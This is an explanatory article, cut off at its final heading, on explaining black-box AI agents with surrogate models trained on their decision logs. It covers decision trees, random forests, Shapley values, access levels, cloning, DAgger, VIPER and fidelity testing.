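# Explaining a black-box agent through a surrogate model trained on its decisions

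## What a surrogate explanation is

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly receives an input, called the state, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, the learned numbers inside it, of which there can be billions. Even engineers who have the weights struggle to work out from them why the agent chose an action. Most of the people who want an explanation, such as customers, accident investigators and regulators, don't have access to the weights.

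To produce a surrogate explanation, someone records the states a black-box agent encountered and the actions it took, trains a second model, the surrogate, to predict the actions from the states, and then explains the surrogate in place of the agent. This method is common in research on agents that learn by trial and error from a reward signal. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and listed 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy, half of them with decision trees. Another 54 train a policy that people can read from the start, such as a set of rules, but only the agent's builder can do this.

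### States, policies and logs

A state is usually given as a list of feature values, such as a position, a speed, and whether a door is open. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action, so the same state can lead to different actions. A decision log is a table with one row per decision, giving the feature values and the action the agent took, but nothing from inside the agent.

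In an invented example, a warehouse robot stops when an obstacle is within two metres and otherwise drives on. The sensor that detects the obstacle also switches on a warning light, and the robot's input includes both the obstacle and the light. The log has 1,000 records. In 500 of them, there is an obstacle, the light is on and the robot stops. In the other 500, there is no obstacle, the light is off and the robot drives on.

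A surrogate for the robot is any model that takes in "obstacle" and "light" and predicts "stop" or "drive on". *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) defines a surrogate more generally as a model *g* trained on pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *x* is an input and *f*(*x*) is the opaque model's output. Training doesn't use correct answers, so if the robot habitually stopped for shadows, a good surrogate would too. Surrogates are usually scored on fidelity, the share of states in which surrogate and agent choose the same action.

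There is a trade-off between a surrogate's fidelity, how easy it is to read, and how much of the agent's behaviour it covers. In a toy example from Poyiadzi and colleagues, a decision tree with seven end points agreed with the opaque model on 92 percent of inputs across the whole range. A bigger tree can agree more often, but it is harder to read. A tree of the same size built for one small region can also agree more often there, but it is no use outside that region.

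### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features. CART, the standard procedure for growing one, starts with all the records in one group, the root, and finds the question that best separates the actions, meaning the one that most reduces impurity. Impurity is zero when every record in a group has the same action and highest when the actions are evenly mixed. A common measure of it is the Gini index, which is one minus the sum of the squares of each action's share.

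For the robot's 1,000 records, the impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. The question "is there an obstacle?" puts all the stops on one side and all the other records on the other. Both sides then have zero impurity, so the drop is the full 0.5. A question unrelated to stopping, such as "is it morning?", would leave about half stops on each side, and the drop would be close to zero. A question that put 400 stops and 100 other records on one side, and the reverse on the other, would leave each side at 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, a drop of 0.18. The warning light reduces impurity exactly as much as the obstacle, so the tree can have either at its root.

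After each split, the procedure repeats inside the two new groups. It stops when a group is pure or when a further split would leave too few records. To predict the action for a new state, one follows the state's answers down the tree to an end point, or leaf, and takes the most frequent action there. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) points out that CART tends to favour features with many possible split points, because they get more chances to produce a large drop in impurity. A distance in centimetres can therefore be chosen over an on-off signal for reasons unrelated to the agent.

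A single decision tree is easy to read but often not very accurate. A random forest combines many trees and predicts the action that gets the most votes. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes the original method. Each tree is trained on records drawn at random with replacement from the full data, so some records appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. Each split considers only a small random group of features, sometimes just one. The trees grow to full size and are not pruned.

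The randomness is meant to make the trees err on different cases. Breiman proved that the forest's error rate is at most ρ(1 − *s*²)/*s*², where *s* measures how clearly the trees' votes favour the right answer on average and ρ is the average correlation between trees. He expected the bound to be loose, but it falls, as the actual error does, when the trees get better or less alike. On a data set of letters of the alphabet, the individual trees were wrong 19.8 percent of the time and the forest 3.5 percent. In the robot example, if each split used one randomly chosen feature, about as many trees would split on the light as on the obstacle.

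The drawback of a forest is that nobody can take in a hundred full-grown trees, and Breiman himself already called it a "black box". Mairhöfer and colleagues treat the forest as the model that needs a surrogate, and compare 12 methods for reducing it to something a person can read. An investigator who chooses a forest as the surrogate therefore gets a more faithful but more complex model, and needs another tool to get an explanation out of it.

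### The Shapley value

The usual tool is attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a decision. The most common kind comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how to divide a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a 100-seat parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so any two parties can pass it but no party can alone. If the parties join the "yes" side one at a time, the second to join creates the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, even C.

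For an agent, the players are the features and the result is the probability of the action. Write *v*(*C*) for the probability that the agent takes the action when only the features in the set *C* are known. With *n* features in the full set *F*, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

The square bracket is the change in probability when feature *i* joins the features already known. The fraction in front is the share of all *n*! orders in which exactly the features in *C* come before *i*. In words, the formula reveals the features one by one, notes how much the probability moves when *i* appears, and averages that movement over every possible order. With two features there are only two orders, and the value of feature 1 is

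$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

The values of all features add up to the difference between the model's output when every feature is known and its output when none is. Features that always make the same difference get the same value, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. Shapley proved that no other rule has these properties and also gives each feature, when two games are added together, the sum of its values in the separate games.

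The proof takes *v* as given, but a policy network does not supply it, because the network needs all its inputs at once and has no defined behaviour when some are missing. Beechey and colleagues show how this affects attributions with the example of a self-driving car that turns right at a junction, where a road sign gives a direction and a distance. Suppose the car follows the direction when it is visible and otherwise picks a side at random. Direction then gets a value of 0.5 for the right turn and distance gets 0. If instead either piece of information alone is enough to make the car turn right, and it still picks at random when neither is visible, each gets 0.25. The two cars behave identically at this junction when the whole sign is visible, yet their attributions differ. Calculating attributions therefore requires a choice about how to treat missing inputs, and several methods for filling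 them in are in use. When the explanation uses a surrogate, *v* is calculated from the surrogate's predictions, without using the agent.

### Log, queries, weights

How much of this anyone can check depends on their access to the agent. Papers label levels of access by colour, but they don't all define the labels the same way. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access means being able to send a system inputs and analyse its outputs, grey-box access adds a partial view of its workings, and white-box access covers the weights, the architecture and all internal activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes similar distinctions. But in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use "grey-box" for the access of a company that has the logs and configuration of a system it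 deploys but cannot see inside the model. For surrogate explanations, it is simpler to describe access by what the investigator can do with the agent.

An investigator who has only a log cannot run or query the agent. They can fit a surrogate, test it on records they held back, and describe patterns among the combinations of feature values that occur in the log. This is less access than most authors mean by "black-box", and it is common after an accident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients toward a fraudulent product. By the time the regulator investigates, the provider has updated the model. The regulator could query the new version but would have only records of the version that did the harm. Logs should become easier to find because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

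Query access lets the investigator choose inputs and see the resulting decisions. They can change one feature while keeping the others fixed, for instance by presenting the robot with an obstacle and no light. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders often get no more access than this to the most advanced models, and even this is at the developer's discretion.

Anyone with the weights and architecture can run the agent as often as they like, so they also have query access. They can also record the network's internal activity as it turns an input into an action, or alter part of the network and observe the effect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating the results of such methods as indicators, not automatic proof of a cause, because the methods are often approximate in large models. Even so, in their financial case, the provider has the weights and training data and reaches a high-confidence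 finding, while the regulator has to use a surrogate and reaches a low-confidence one.

### From agent to written explanation

The full procedure logs the agent's decisions, trains a forest on the log, computes attributions from the forest, and has a person or a language model put the attributions into sentences. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, applied nearly all of it to neural networks that score student essays. The steps are the same, although a grader doesn't act repeatedly in a changing world as an agent does. For each of three writing tasks, they had roughly 12,700 student texts and two networks, one per trait. They described every text by 61 measurable features, such as sentence length and vocabulary, and trained forests of 100 trees to predict the networks' scores. On texts held back from training, the forests accounted for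 between 81 and 95 percent of the variation in those scores. They then computed Shapley values with SHAP, a widely used method, and had a language model describe how the important features matched the grading rubric.

Errors can occur at every link. The log may contain the wrong data, or too little of the right data. One of the 61 essay features is labelled "average word frequency", but the code computes it from word length, so anyone who trusted the label would misreport what the forest relies on. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) recorded 1,000 games per environment from agents that play video games. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents always took the same action, so there was no variation to attribute and its attributions were close to zero.

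The forest may then fit the log badly. At 81 percent, it misses about a fifth of the variation in the essay scores. Hemenway and Wolfe state that their SHAP values directly explain the forest's predictions, and explain the grading network only as far as the forest reproduces it. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compares many surrogates of one simulation, the Schelling model of how neighbourhoods segregate. The surrogates fell into groups with different patterns of feature importance, and the paper concludes that in most cases their explanations characterised the surrogate and not the simulation. Qian and colleagues avoid relying on the surrogate for attributions by computing Shapley values on the original policy and using the surrogate as a readable summary, but this requires access to a policy they can run.

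The last step, turning numbers or rules into prose, is the easiest to overlook. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to the decisions of simulated search-and-rescue robots, then had a language model (GPT-4) explain each action from the path through the tree that led to it. A robot heading east might be exploring or might be on its way to clear rubble. Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume rescue in such ambiguous cases, and when the robot was in fact exploring, it identified the strategy in none, or almost none, of 20 sampled cases. With the path, it got 90 percent right. The explanations still contained some invented details, however, and the 29 people in the study could not reliably spot them.

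### Three meanings of "why"

Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" may want to know which inputs go with the action. In the robot's log, the obstacle and the light are both present in every record of a stop and absent from all other records. A surrogate answers this question well if its fidelity is high and the new situations resemble the recorded ones, and that answer is often all anyone needs. Zhang and colleagues found that people given their explanations had about four times the odds of predicting a robot's next action correctly as people given none. They concede that nothing guarantees the explanations match the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation can still be useful, just as people get by with rough theories of their pets' behavior.

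Someone about to replace the warning light wants to know instead which inputs would change the action, for example, whether the robot would still stop for an obstacle if the bulb had failed. Saulières calls the answer a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the part of the state that one would have to modify to get a different action. Answering the question requires decisions from states that differ in only one feature. Some logs happen to contain enough of these, but the robot's log contains none, so a surrogate's answer there is a guess, though someone with query access to the robot could test it in a minute.

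An engineer who wants to repair or retrain the robot may need to know what computation inside the network produced the stop. No number of queries can settle this, because two networks can respond identically to every input but compute those responses differently. One might estimate a distance and compare it with a threshold, while the other might match the scene against patterns from its training. A surrogate can likewise reproduce its agent's decisions through a different computation. Mairhöfer and colleagues note that close agreement in predictions does not imply similar decision structures, and Hemenway and Wolfe warn against reading the features that are important in their forest as parts of the grading network's internal process. One of those features, a composite they named "analytical sophistication", can rank high in the forest even if nothing in the network corresponds to it.

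## Collecting the decisions and training the surrogate

A surrogate can learn only from the columns and records in the log of the agent's decisions, so its quality depends first on that log. An operator can decide in advance what to log, but an investigator who arrives after an accident has to use whatever log exists.

### What to record

The log should contain the input as the agent received it, which can differ a lot from what was happening around it. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that defend a computer network by shutting machines down or cutting them off. Every 30 seconds, software collected new alerts, converted each one that matched its rules into one of 11 kinds of attack step, and entered the results in a database that served as the agents' input. When an agent shut down a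 machine, the software deleted that machine from the database. Rebuilding the input from the raw alerts would therefore train the surrogate on events and machines that were not in the agent's input.

The order of the records matters too. In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) say that an outside observer can collect the state, action and reward at each step, the order of the steps, and the first and last state of each episode (one run of the task from start to finish, such as a game or a delivery). They object that most tree surrogates use only the states and actions and ignore the order. Their tree uses the order and the rewards to also estimate how well the agent will do from each kind of state and where it is likely to go next.

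The log should also record how the agent turned its probabilities into an action. A stochastic policy can draw an action at random from its probabilities, or software can always take the most probable one, as Nyberg and colleagues did. This choice can greatly affect performance. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) trained agents on a small maze with a key and a locked door. When he stopped training early, the agents scored far lower if they always took their most probable action than if they drew from their probabilities. The probabilities are worth logging if they are available, because "stop, 55 percent" is more informative than "stop". An operator can also randomise some of the inputs during logging, which makes it easier to check causes later.

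### Versions and episodes

Every record needs the agent's version number. If an update changes the warehouse robot's stopping distance from two metres to three, and a log pools both versions equally, half of the records with an obstacle between two and three metres away will show a stop. A surrogate trained without the version number can't learn a rule for that range, although each version followed one exactly. The investigator can include the version as an input or train a separate surrogate for each version. A retrained agent counts as a new version even if nobody changed the settings. Garrido-Merchán trained 15 agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and extracted a separate set of rules from each.

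The next step is to set aside some of the data for testing, and it is safest to hold out whole episodes. Consecutive records from a robot may be half a second apart and almost identical. If one is in the training data and its neighbour is in the test data, a surrogate can score well by memorising. Because neighbouring records are so similar, a log with many records may also contain less evidence than it appears to. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that the standard guarantee on a copied policy's error improves with the number of episodes but may not improve with their length, so in the worst case ten long missions count as only ten examples.

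Each tree in a random forest leaves out about a third of the records, and practitioners often score the forest on these left-out records. In a decision log, a left-out record usually has neighbours from the same episode in the tree's training data, so the score comes out too high. Drawing whole episodes instead of single records for each tree avoids this.

The test episodes also need to include enough of the rare actions. Nyberg and colleagues' automated defenders waited in 85 to 94 percent of their decisions, so a surrogate that always predicted "wait" would match them at that rate but miss every intervention.

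### Choosing the features

Many agents take in images or other raw data, but a decision tree needs a list of quantities that a person can name. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trained a tree to copy an agent that played the video game Pong from images. The tree received seven numbers describing the positions and movements of the ball and the paddle. Zhang and colleagues described each Pac-Man state by the walls and nearby ghosts on each side, the direction of the closest food, and whether the ghosts were frightened. The explanation can mention only the listed quantities, so a tree built on those seven numbers could not show whether the Pong agent reacted to anything else on the screen.

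The choice of features can matter more than the choice of model. Garrido-Merchán trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid, then used the same procedure to fit decision trees to their decisions with two sets of features. One set gave absolute positions, such as the agent's column number, and the other described where things were relative to the agent. With absolute positions, the trees had a median of 359 leaves and scored 0.61 when used to play the game, compared with the agents' 0.97. With relative features, 17 leaves were enough to match the agents. On a 16-by-16 grid, the trees with relative features still scored 0.97, while those with absolute positions scored zero. This is a good reason to prefer relative features for this task, but it doesn't show whether the agents' networks compute anything like them.

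Nyberg and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to copy one of their network defenders with a decision tree. The defender distinguishes machines by their type and connections, so it can handle new networks. The tree's input was tied to particular machines, and they concluded that the tree did not fully represent the defender's policy.

### A vessel with a missing input

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, applied the whole procedure to unmanned vessels, in simulation and then on the Charles River in Boston. The control software switches each vessel between six behaviours: wait, transit, survey, hold position, replanned transit and avoid obstacle. They interviewed an expert from the company that makes the software to find out which inputs mattered, and settled on five features: whether a plan is ready,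 the current objective, the type of progress on it, whether that objective has changed, and whether the vessel has found an obstacle. Ten simulated missions, averaging 22.5 minutes each, produced 5,056 records.

They compared five kinds of surrogate. A decision tree predicted the behaviour correctly 89.8 percent of the time and a neural network 89.9 percent, so they chose the tree, which they limited to 15 leaves. On 1,331 records from the river trial, the tree was correct 99 percent of the time. The trial was probably an easier test than the simulation because it left out the "hold position" behaviour, which had been involved in many of the tree's errors.

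Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that most of the errors came from a missing input. In the simulations, the tree confused transit, survey and hold position because the progress feature did not always match what the vessel was doing. It also made errors when the vessel had found an obstacle but continued with its objective. They suggest that in both cases the software was using some internal state that the five features left out. The tree and the neural network performed almost equally well, which fits this explanation, because the more flexible network should have done clearly better if the tree had been too simple.

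One of these errors led to a false explanation. A vessel was already surveying its area, but the progress feature still had the value it takes during transit. The tree therefore predicted transit, and the system reported that the vessel was moving towards the area to perform a survey. The Shapley values did not reveal the error, because they were identical to those from an earlier moment when the tree had correctly predicted transit. A simple check of the prediction against the recorded behaviour, "survey", would have caught the error, and the system could have withheld the explanation.

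### When the agent remembers

A common kind of missing input is information about earlier events. Suppose the warehouse robot ignores a first alarm and stops only on the second alarm in a row. Its log has 1,000 records: 600 without an alarm, 200 with a first alarm and 200 with a second. The robot drives on in the 800 records without a second alarm and stops in the other 200. It follows a fixed rule, but the log has only one feature, "alarm now".

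The surrogate can't distinguish between the 400 alarm records, half of which are stops. Their impurity is 0.5, and no further split on the current alarm can reduce it. In a forest, some trees' random samples contain slightly more stops and others slightly more drives, so about half of the trees predict "stop" and the rest "drive on". The vote is close to 50:50, and a reader might conclude that the robot chooses at random. With this feature, any surrogate can reach at most 80 percent fidelity.

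Adding the previous alarm as a second feature fixes this. Splitting the 400 alarm records by whether there was an alarm just before puts all 200 stops in one group and all 200 drives in the other. Both groups have zero impurity, so a surrogate can reach 100 percent accuracy.

When there are few features and each takes few values, the investigator can check for this problem before training by grouping records with identical features and counting the actions in each group. If a group contains different actions, the agent either acted at random or used information missing from the log. The highest fidelity any model can reach on that log is the share of records whose action is the most frequent one in their group. Nyberg and colleagues' agents had no memory and always gave the same action for the same input, so a mixed group in one of their logs would point to a recording error.

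It is often unclear how many earlier steps to include in the surrogate's input. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a model to play the video game Super Mario Bros. from the last four images and the last six actions, which came to 27,152 features. Each extra step enlarges the table. The "previous" step must also come from the same episode, and gaps in the log can make it older than the investigator assumes. In the network defence experiments, the software requested a decision only when something in the database had changed, so two neighbouring decisions could be several minutes apart.

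Adding the agent's previous action as a feature is riskier. A vessel that surveys for ten minutes produces many consecutive records of the same behaviour, so a surrogate can reach very high fidelity by predicting the previous action again. The explanation would then be that the vessel is surveying because it was surveying a moment ago, which leaves out why it started.

### Choosing the model

A small decision tree is the natural choice when people will read the surrogate itself. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can always trace the rules behind a deep tree's decision but cannot do the tree's computations themselves. In Bastani and colleagues' work, a tree that copied an agent controlling a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes.

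Besides being accurate, a random forest gives an explanation that changes less when a few records change. The share of trees that vote for an action also roughly measures how clear-cut the decision was. The main alternative is boosting, which grows small trees one after another and fits each to the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted trees are often more accurate than a forest on tables of features, but they need more tuning and can fit noise. Like forests, they suit an investigator who plans to compute attributions anyway.

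A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It works well when the agent weighs its inputs against each other, and badly when the effect of one feature reverses depending on another. Trees handle such reversals well but weighted sums badly. If a robot brakes when its speed plus its load exceeds some limit, the border between braking and driving is a slanted line on a chart of speed against load. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán calculated that for lists of rules built from such tests, with *d* features and *B* intervals per feature, disagreement with the agent shrinks in proportion to 1/*B*, while the number of small regions along the border grows in proportion to *B*^(*d*−1). Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many regions with two features and 128 times as many with eight.

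No single type of surrogate model is best for every task. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compares about 40,000 copies of trained agents, made using linear models, ordinary trees, trees that can split on weighted sums of features, and small neural networks. The small networks tended to score best on simple control tasks, and trees tended to score best on Atari games where the input describes the objects on the screen. Fitting these models takes little compute, so an investigator can try several on the same training episodes and keep the simplest one that comes close to the best. Qian and colleagues kept three for the same policy because each gives different information. A tree gives if-then rules, linear regression gives a weight for each feature, and logistic regression gives the probabilities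 of the actions.

### Training on the log alone

The simplest way to train a surrogate is to treat the log as an ordinary prediction problem. In research on agents, this is known as behavioural cloning. Given *N* records of a state *s* and an action *a*, and a family *G* of possible models, such as all trees with up to 15 leaves, it looks for the model with the fewest disagreements:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\,[\,g(s_i)\neq a_i\,]$$

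The bracket equals 1 when the model's action differs from the agent's in a record, and 0 otherwise. In practice, the training procedure minimises something similar but easier to compute, such as the impurity of a tree's leaves. Cloning doesn't require access to the agent, so it is the only option for an investigator who has just a log.

The log's weakness is that it contains only states the agent reached by its own decisions. In Ross and colleagues' Super Mario experiments, the demonstrations came from a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A clone trained on them sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle, a position the training data did not cover, and stayed stuck there. More demonstrations didn't help, because they contained more of the same early jumps. Extra laps didn't help either in a kart-racing game where a human driver supplied the demonstrations.

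The gap matters little if the surrogate only has to explain logged decisions, because it never plays the game and so can't get stuck. It becomes a problem when someone lets the surrogate act in the agent's place, where small errors can build up over an episode, or asks it about situations the agent avoided.

### Letting the agent label new states: DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

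1. Run the agent and record its states and actions.
2. Train a surrogate on these records.
3. Let the surrogate act in the environment and record the states it reaches.
4. Ask the agent which action it would take in each of those states.
5. Add these states, with the agent's answers, to the data and train a new surrogate on everything collected so far.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then keep the surrogate that does best on a separate test.

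In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 records. After 15 rounds, the surrogate no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario, the surrogates from early rounds got stuck at obstacles, and the planning program supplied the right action for those positions, so later surrogates learned to free themselves. Letting the planning program make some of the moves during data collection also helped slightly, because Mario then spent less time stuck in the same place.

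Step 4 requires query access. Suppose a surrogate of the warehouse robot drives to within 20 centimetres of a shelf. The real robot always stopped at two metres, so its log doesn't show what it would do at 20 centimetres, and the investigator has to query the robot to find out. If the robot has a memory, the query must also include the events that led up to that point. Step 3 requires a simulator, or a real environment where mistakes do little harm. Someone who has only a log can't carry out either step. Zhang and colleagues say that their method needs only observed states and actions, but they fit their trees with DAgger, so anyone using the method on a log alone would have to replace DAgger with cloning.

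DAgger doesn't always do much better than cloning. Garrido-Merchán compared the two on three control tasks. In a simulated moon landing, the cloned rules crashed the lander at every level of detail he tried, while DAgger raised the score to 155, compared with 221 for the agent. On a task where a two-part arm has to swing itself upwards, the two methods scored almost the same, because the arm tends to recover from a wrong move. In the larger comparison by Kohler and colleagues, DAgger did better than cloning on both the simple control tasks and the simulated robots.

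Foster and colleagues argue that the theoretical case against cloning was overstated. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more the lower the probability it gave to the agent's actual action. They prove that, with this loss and a deterministic agent that follows the same rule at every step, DAgger-style training cannot in general do better than cloning for the same number of episodes. The proof assumes that the family of models contains the agent's own policy. That is plausible when one neural network copies a similar one, but much less so when a forest with seven features copies a network that takes images as input. The result therefore gives little reassurance about cloning surrogates for explanations, and the extra answers from DAgger are worth having when the agent is available.

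### VIPER and the agent's action values

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally important, although some decisions matter far more than others. In Pong, the direction in which the paddle moves hardly matters while the ball is flying away, but it can decide the point when the ball is close. Bastani and colleagues used this in VIPER, a method from 2018 that many later studies of tree surrogates take as their point of comparison. It follows the same rounds as DAgger, but before training each tree it redraws the records so that important states appear more often. The weight of a state *s* is

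$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*), the action value, is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards, and *V*(*s*) is the total to expect if it takes its preferred action. The weight is therefore how much expected reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action in that state instead of its preferred one.

For agents that don't compute action values during training, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability the agent gives each action. If a robot gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 and "drive on" 0.01, the weight is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the weight is about 0.2. VIPER would draw the first record about 23 times as often as the second.

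The resulting tree is much smaller: VIPER needed 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that even smaller trees can sometimes do as well. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees whose safety a computer could verify, so they cared most about how well the tree played. An investigator who wants an explanation may care just as much about the ordinary decisions, which appear less often in VIPER's resampled data. VIPER also needs the most access of the three methods. Like DAgger, it requires the agent's decisions in new states, but it also requires the agent's action values or probabilities, which a decision log usually lacks.

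## Testing whether the surrogate decides as the agent does

The first test of a trained surrogate is its fidelity on the held-out episodes, meaning the share of records in which its action matches the agent's. There is no agreed pass mark. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found no standard protocol and no consensus on what to measure. Fidelity is one of the seven qualities they list. The investigator therefore has to judge how good a figure such as 95 percent is, which depends a lot on how varied the agent's behaviour is.

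### Fidelity for each action

Suppose that on a quiet night the warehouse robot continues in 950 of 1,000 test records and stops in 50. A surrogate that always predicts "continue" has a fidelity of 95 percent, although it misses all the stops, which are probably what people want explained. Another surrogate predicts 40 of the 50 stops but also predicts a stop in 40 records where the robot continued. It makes 50 errors, so its fidelity is also 95 percent.

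Measuring fidelity separately for each action distinguishes the two surrogates. The always-continue surrogate predicts none of the robot's 50 stops, while the other predicts 80 percent of them. Checking how many predicted stops actually happened is also useful. The better surrogate predicts 80 stops, but the robot made only half of them. An investigator who relied on this surrogate would have explanations for 40 stops that never happened.

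A single number that corrects for lopsided behaviour is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the fidelity, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if the surrogate predicted each action as often as it does, but at random moments. For the always-continue surrogate, *pₑ* is 0.95, so kappa is 0. For the other surrogate, *pₑ* is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878, and kappa is about 0.59.

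If the agent and the surrogate both take the same single action throughout, the formula gives zero divided by zero. This is appropriate, because such a log can't be used to test the surrogate. Qian and colleagues fitted a decision tree to 173,506 records of the Ms. Pac-Man agent that always took the same action. The tree had a single leaf and matched the agent perfectly.

If an agent chooses its actions at random and gives "stop" a probability of 55 percent in some state, even the best surrogate will match only 55 percent of its choices there. If the probabilities are available, the investigator can instead compare the surrogate with the agent's most probable action. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) did this in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, for an agent that reroutes electricity in a simulated grid when lines come close to overloading. A decision tree with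 100 leaves matched the agent's most probable action in 78.3 percent of test states, while a forest of 100 trees matched it in only 63.3 percent. They suspect that the forest did worse because they had trained both models on three random draws of the agent's action per state, so the same state often appeared with conflicting actions.

The surrogate tree's action was also among the agent's three most probable actions 99.9 percent of the time. But two of the agent's 219 possible actions dominated its choices, so a surrogate that chose only those two would probably score well too.

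### Fidelity for different groups

An average can also hide a kind of case where the surrogate does badly. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such cases in models that predict whether people earn over $50,000, pass the bar exam, die in intensive care or reoffend. They fitted several kinds of explanation model to each opaque model, then compared the overall fidelity with the lowest fidelity for any group defined by sex or race.

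The largest gaps appeared when a neural network predicted which law students would pass the bar. With LIME, a method that fits a small linear model around each decision, fidelity for one racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. With surrogates for the whole model, the gap was 11.5 points for a decision tree and 13.5 for a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. On the other three data sets, no whole-model surrogate had a gap above 1.5 points. Large gaps are therefore not inevitable, but the overall figure does not reveal them, since LIME's overall fidelity was above 85 percent throughout.

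The gaps in fidelity are also hard to predict. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, and training the trees on equal numbers of records from each group did not reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

Such gaps matter most when someone uses the surrogate to judge whether the agent is fair. Suppose an agent approves 60 percent of loan applications from each of two groups, while its surrogate approves 60 percent from one group and 50 percent from the other. Inspecting the surrogate would suggest a ten-point bias that the agent doesn't have. A surrogate can also hide a real bias. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the distortion in the gap between the groups' approval rates equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups, where errors in opposite directions cancel out.

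For a robot, the groups might be day and night shifts, or loaded and unloaded runs. Fidelity is easy to calculate for each group, but each group has fewer records than the whole log, so the figures are less certain.

### How much a test can prove

A surrogate that matches the agent in every test record may still disagree with it elsewhere. If the true rate of disagreement is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent records is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper bound on the disagreement rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By this approximation, known as the rule of three, the upper bound after 1,000 records without a disagreement is 0.3 percent.

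Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. This makes a big difference for rare actions. If the 1,000 records include only 50 stops and the surrogate predicts all of them, the upper bound for stops is 3/50, so the surrogate could still be missing up to 6 percent of the agent's stops.

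The rule assumes independent records, but neighbouring records from one episode are often nearly identical, so a surrogate that gets one of them right will probably get the others right too. The standard correction divides the number of records by the design effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the average number of records per episode and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same episode. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is about 29 percent of the nominal one.

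If the robot's 1,000 test records come from 20 episodes of 50 records each, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample to about 169 and raises the upper bound from 0.3 to 1.8 percent. With a perfect correlation, the effective sample is only 20, one for each episode, and the bound is about 14 percent. The correction is approximate, and the investigator can't estimate *ρ* from a test without any disagreements, because such a test contains no information about how disagreements cluster. The cautious choice is to count episodes, which reduces the 5,056 simulated vessel records that Gavriilidis and colleagues collected to a sample of ten.

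When the surrogate and the agent sometimes disagree, the investigator can calculate clustered standard errors, which account for the grouping. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for tests of language models that ask several questions about the same passage, and says that some published confidence intervals for such tests are probably too narrow.

### When the surrogate acts for itself

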